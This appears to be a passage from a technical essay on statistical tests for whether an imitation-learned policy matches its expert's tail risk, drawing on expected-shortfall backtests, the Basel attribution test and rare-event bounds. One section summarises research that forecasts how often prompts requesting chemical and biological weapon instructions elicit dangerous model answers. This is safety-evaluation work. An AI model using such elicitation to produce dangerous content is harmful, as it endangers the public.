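Z₁ and Z₂ both average zero for a perfect copy and become negative if the learner's tail is worse. Z₁ depends only on how large the exceedances are, while Z₂ also falls when there are more of them.

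Suppose the expert loses more than $8,000 in 2.5% of runs and $10,000 on average in those runs. A perfect copy would average 6.25 exceedances in 250 runs. If the learner has nine, averaging $14,000, then

Z₁ = 1 − 14,000/10,000 = −0.4

Z₂ = 1 − (9 × 14,000)/(6.25 × 10,000) = −1.02

Kupiec's statistic for nine exceedances is only 1.1, so the count alone is not unusual. For 250 observations and α = 2.5%, Acerbi and Szekely found that a limit of −0.7 for Z₂ gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% for a wide range of loss distributions, and a limit of −1.8 gives about 0.01%. The learner fails at −0.7 but not at −1.8. For other sample sizes or values of α, the evaluator must find the limits by simulation.

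The third statistic, Z₃, is more general but needs more information. It ranks each result within the whole forecast distribution, then estimates the expected shortfall those ranks imply. To adapt it, the evaluator would need the expert's full return distribution.

Acerbi and Szekely measured how often each test detects different kinds of error in 250 observations. The table gives three of their cases, with false-alarm rates of just over 4%. The last column is the ordinary count of losses beyond the 1% value at risk.

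| How actual losses differ from the forecast | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss 22% larger | not applicable | 51.8% | 25.2% | 37.4% |
| Heavier tails, same variance | not applicable | 8.6% | 31.4% | 7.4% |
| Heavier tails, same 2.5% value at risk | 44.7% | 16.0% | 39.3% | 13.8% |

The middle row most closely represents a learner that matches its expert's average and spread but has worse extremes. In that row, Z₂ detects the change only slightly more often than it raises a false alarm. An evaluator concerned about this kind of change should also use Z₃, but should still expect to miss the change more than half the time with only 250 runs.

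The published limits also assume that the forecast is exact, but an expert's expected shortfall is an estimate, and 250 expert runs would include only about six from the worst 2.5%. If the expert can't supply many more runs than the learner, shuffling the labels is safer because it treats both sets of runs as equally uncertain.

### The Basel attribution test

Kupiec's test and its successors compare forecasts with outcomes. The profit-and-loss attribution test instead compares two daily series, so it looks like a natural template for comparing an expert with a learner. One series is the change in the value of a desk's positions according to the bank's pricing systems, and the other is the change according to the simplified model the bank uses to measure risk. Both hold the previous evening's positions fixed, and the test covers the most recent 250 trading days.

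The Basel standard uses two measures. The first, Spearman's rank correlation, shows whether good and bad days coincide in the two series. The bank ranks the 250 results in each series from lowest to highest and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The second, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the two distributions of daily results without regard to their dates. A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the statistic is below 0.09. It is in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.70 or the statistic is above 0.12, and otherwise in the amber zone. A desk in the red zone must use the regulator's standard formula, which typically requires more capital.

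In the in-or-out example, suppose both traders hold the same asset at the same size, and on any day in the position a gain and a loss are equally likely. In the long run, the two measures would be:

| Compared with the expert | Rank correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy, same random draws | 1.00 | 0 |
| Flawed learner, same random draws | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Perfect copy, separate draws | 0.10 | 0 |
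| Flawed learner, separate draws | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Rank correlation measures whether two traders did the same thing on the same day. When the learners and the expert use the same random draws, the flawed learner falls in the red zone and the perfect copy in the green. When they use separate draws, both learners fall deep in the red zone, and the flawed one scores slightly higher because it holds the position on more days and so overlaps with the expert more often. The test is therefore useful when the expert is a program whose randomness the evaluator can control, or when neither policy involves chance.

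The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has the opposite weakness. It ignores dates, so separate draws don't distort it, but the flawed learner passes easily. Both traders make nothing on most days, and an extra 8.2% of days in the position, split between gains and losses, moves the cumulative distribution by only 4.1 percentage points. The statistic is more informative for quantities that describe a whole spell or run, such as spell length, maximum drawdown or total return. The Basel thresholds don't apply to those quantities, because they correspond to error rates for two independent series of 250 independent days. Comparing 40 runs with 40 others requires a much higher limit, about 0.30 at the 5% level.

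The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted on June 4, notes that several trading desks had difficulty passing the test even where their models may not have been at fault. It therefore keeps the test for monitoring only, with no direct effect on capital, until the end of 2029. According to the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the change takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

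The Bank of England proposed in June 2026 to extend its own monitoring period for the test from one year to three. The British rules on internal models are due to start in January 2028. American regulators published a new proposal in March 2026, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the attribution test as one of two that a desk would have to pass every quarter under it. Wilkes (2026), in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, reported on November 24 that a workshop in mid-October had discussed possible changes to the test itself. The thresholds of 0.80 and 0.09 are thus an international standard that major jurisdictions have been reluctant to enforce, and they have no special authority as a measure of faithful imitation.

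### Events too rare to count

A learner that completes n runs without a disaster may have been safe or lucky. If its chance of disaster per run is p, it completes them all safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, which is approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 250 clean runs, the chance of disaster could still be 1.2% per run. Bringing the limit down to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean runs.

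If an expert has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a perfect copy has only a 5% chance of completing those 3,000 runs without a disaster, so it would be unfair to require none. A more sensible tolerance would be twice the expert's rate. In 6,000 runs, a perfect copy would average six disasters, and observing six would put the upper limit on its disaster rate just under 0.2%, which is within that tolerance.

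The absence of emergency stops can also be a warning. According to MathWorks's documentation, Kupiec's statistic reduces to −2n log(1 − p) when x = 0. If the expert makes an emergency stop in 1% of runs, the statistic passes 3.84 after 192 runs without one. But a perfect copy of the expert would make no stops in 192 runs 14.5% of the time, nearly three times the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The limit of 3.84 is an approximation for large counts, and it is inaccurate when the expected count is only about two. Exact binomial probabilities, which require 299 runs without a stop in this example, are the better choice for rare events.

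When thousands of runs are impractical, testers can extrapolate from near-disasters to disasters. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for dangerous answers from language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to answer billions. Each prompt has some probability of producing the dangerous answer, often tiny but seldom zero, so a single harmless response doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The researchers estimated this probability either from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular dangerous answer, or by sampling many responses to the same prompt and counting the dangerous ones.

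They then asked how large the highest probability would be among many more prompts. They gave each prompt the score

s = −log(−log p)

where p is its probability of producing the dangerous answer. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that for many distributions the share of prompts scoring above s eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a s + b

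The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extended the line. On this line, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a probability of one in a million and the worst in a thousand has one in ten thousand. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the worst prompt in ten thousand should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in a hundred thousand about 1.7%.

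Jones and colleagues tested prompts that request instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller, more realistic test that searched sampled responses for key words, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

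An evaluator could apply the method to an imitator by replacing prompts with starting situations. The evaluator would run the learner many times from each situation and use the share of runs with an extreme loss in place of p. Doing the same with the expert would give a second forecast for comparison. But these forecasts are often off by a factor of several, so they can't show that the learner's risk is double the expert's. In the in-or-out example, even the eightfold difference in the chance of a spell lasting more than 20 days would be hard to establish this way. The method is better suited to finding a risk that is a hundred times too high.

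The forecasting method also assumes that the test situations come from the same distribution as those in use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. A trader's ordinary bad days may come from small price movements and a crash from everyone selling at once, so a line fitted to the ordinary bad days would be little help in predicting a crash.

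### Faulty simulators, divided experts and unchosen statistics

Most of these sample sizes are practical only in a simulator, and the simulator may be wrong. Comparing expert and learner in the same simulator removes some of the error, because a mistake that raises both traders' losses equally doesn't change the difference between them. The comparison doesn't remove errors about situations that only the learner reaches. If the expert seldom keeps a patient on a drug for more than six months, the records used to build the simulator contain little about later months, when an overly persistent learner would still be prescribing it.

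If the expert is a program, an evaluator can first run it in the simulator and apply the same tests to its simulated and real records. Any difference between them comes from the simulator. The evaluator can also vary uncertain settings, such as how strongly prices react to orders, and pass the learner only if it stays within tolerance at every setting tested. A short live trial can then compare the learner's real behavior with its simulated behavior over the same dates. This can reveal large simulator errors in less than the four years that a direct comparison with the expert would need. None of these methods helps much with a human expert, who can't be run a thousand times. The evaluator then has only a fixed record of the expert's behavior, and the length of that record limits the precision of every test, however many runs the learner completes.

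Experts also differ from one another. Suppose ten traders hold the position on 10% of days on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between traders. A learner at 18.2% is about two standard deviations from the average, which is unusual but plausible for a single trader. The standard error of the ten traders' average is only 1.3 points, however, and the learner is more than six standard errors from it. The first comparison matters if the learner replaces one trader, and the second matters if copies of it replace all ten, because the firm's total exposure would then nearly double.

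Before testing the learner, it helps to split one expert's record in half and compare the halves, which shows how large a gap arises with no learner involved. The chess researchers did this when they compared two samples of the same champion's games. If the halves fail the test, either the test is too strict or the expert has changed, and the evaluator has to find out which before attributing a failure to the learner.

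A learner may match the expert on every chosen statistic and still differ in some other way. This is more likely if developers train the learner to match the statistics used to test it. As a precaution, someone else can choose a second set of statistics that the developers don't see until training ends.

Another test is to train a classifier to tell the expert's complete runs from the learner's, then measure its accuracy on new runs. If the policies are identical, no classifier can do better than chance, so accuracy reliably above 50% shows that they differ, even if the listed statistics may have missed the difference. The classifier must take whole runs as input, because one that classifies single decisions would share the limitation of GAIL's discriminator. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that the policies match, since a better classifier might have told them apart.

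One run also limits how accurately any classifier can tell two policies apart. In the in-or-out example, the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies over a 250-day run is about 0.5. If a run is equally likely to come from either policy, the best possible classifier would identify the policy correctly between 62% and 83% of the time. Changes in rare events are even harder to detect. If the only change is that a disaster occurs in 1.7% of runs instead of 0.1%, the best possible accuracy is 50.8%, even though the disaster is seventeen times as likely.
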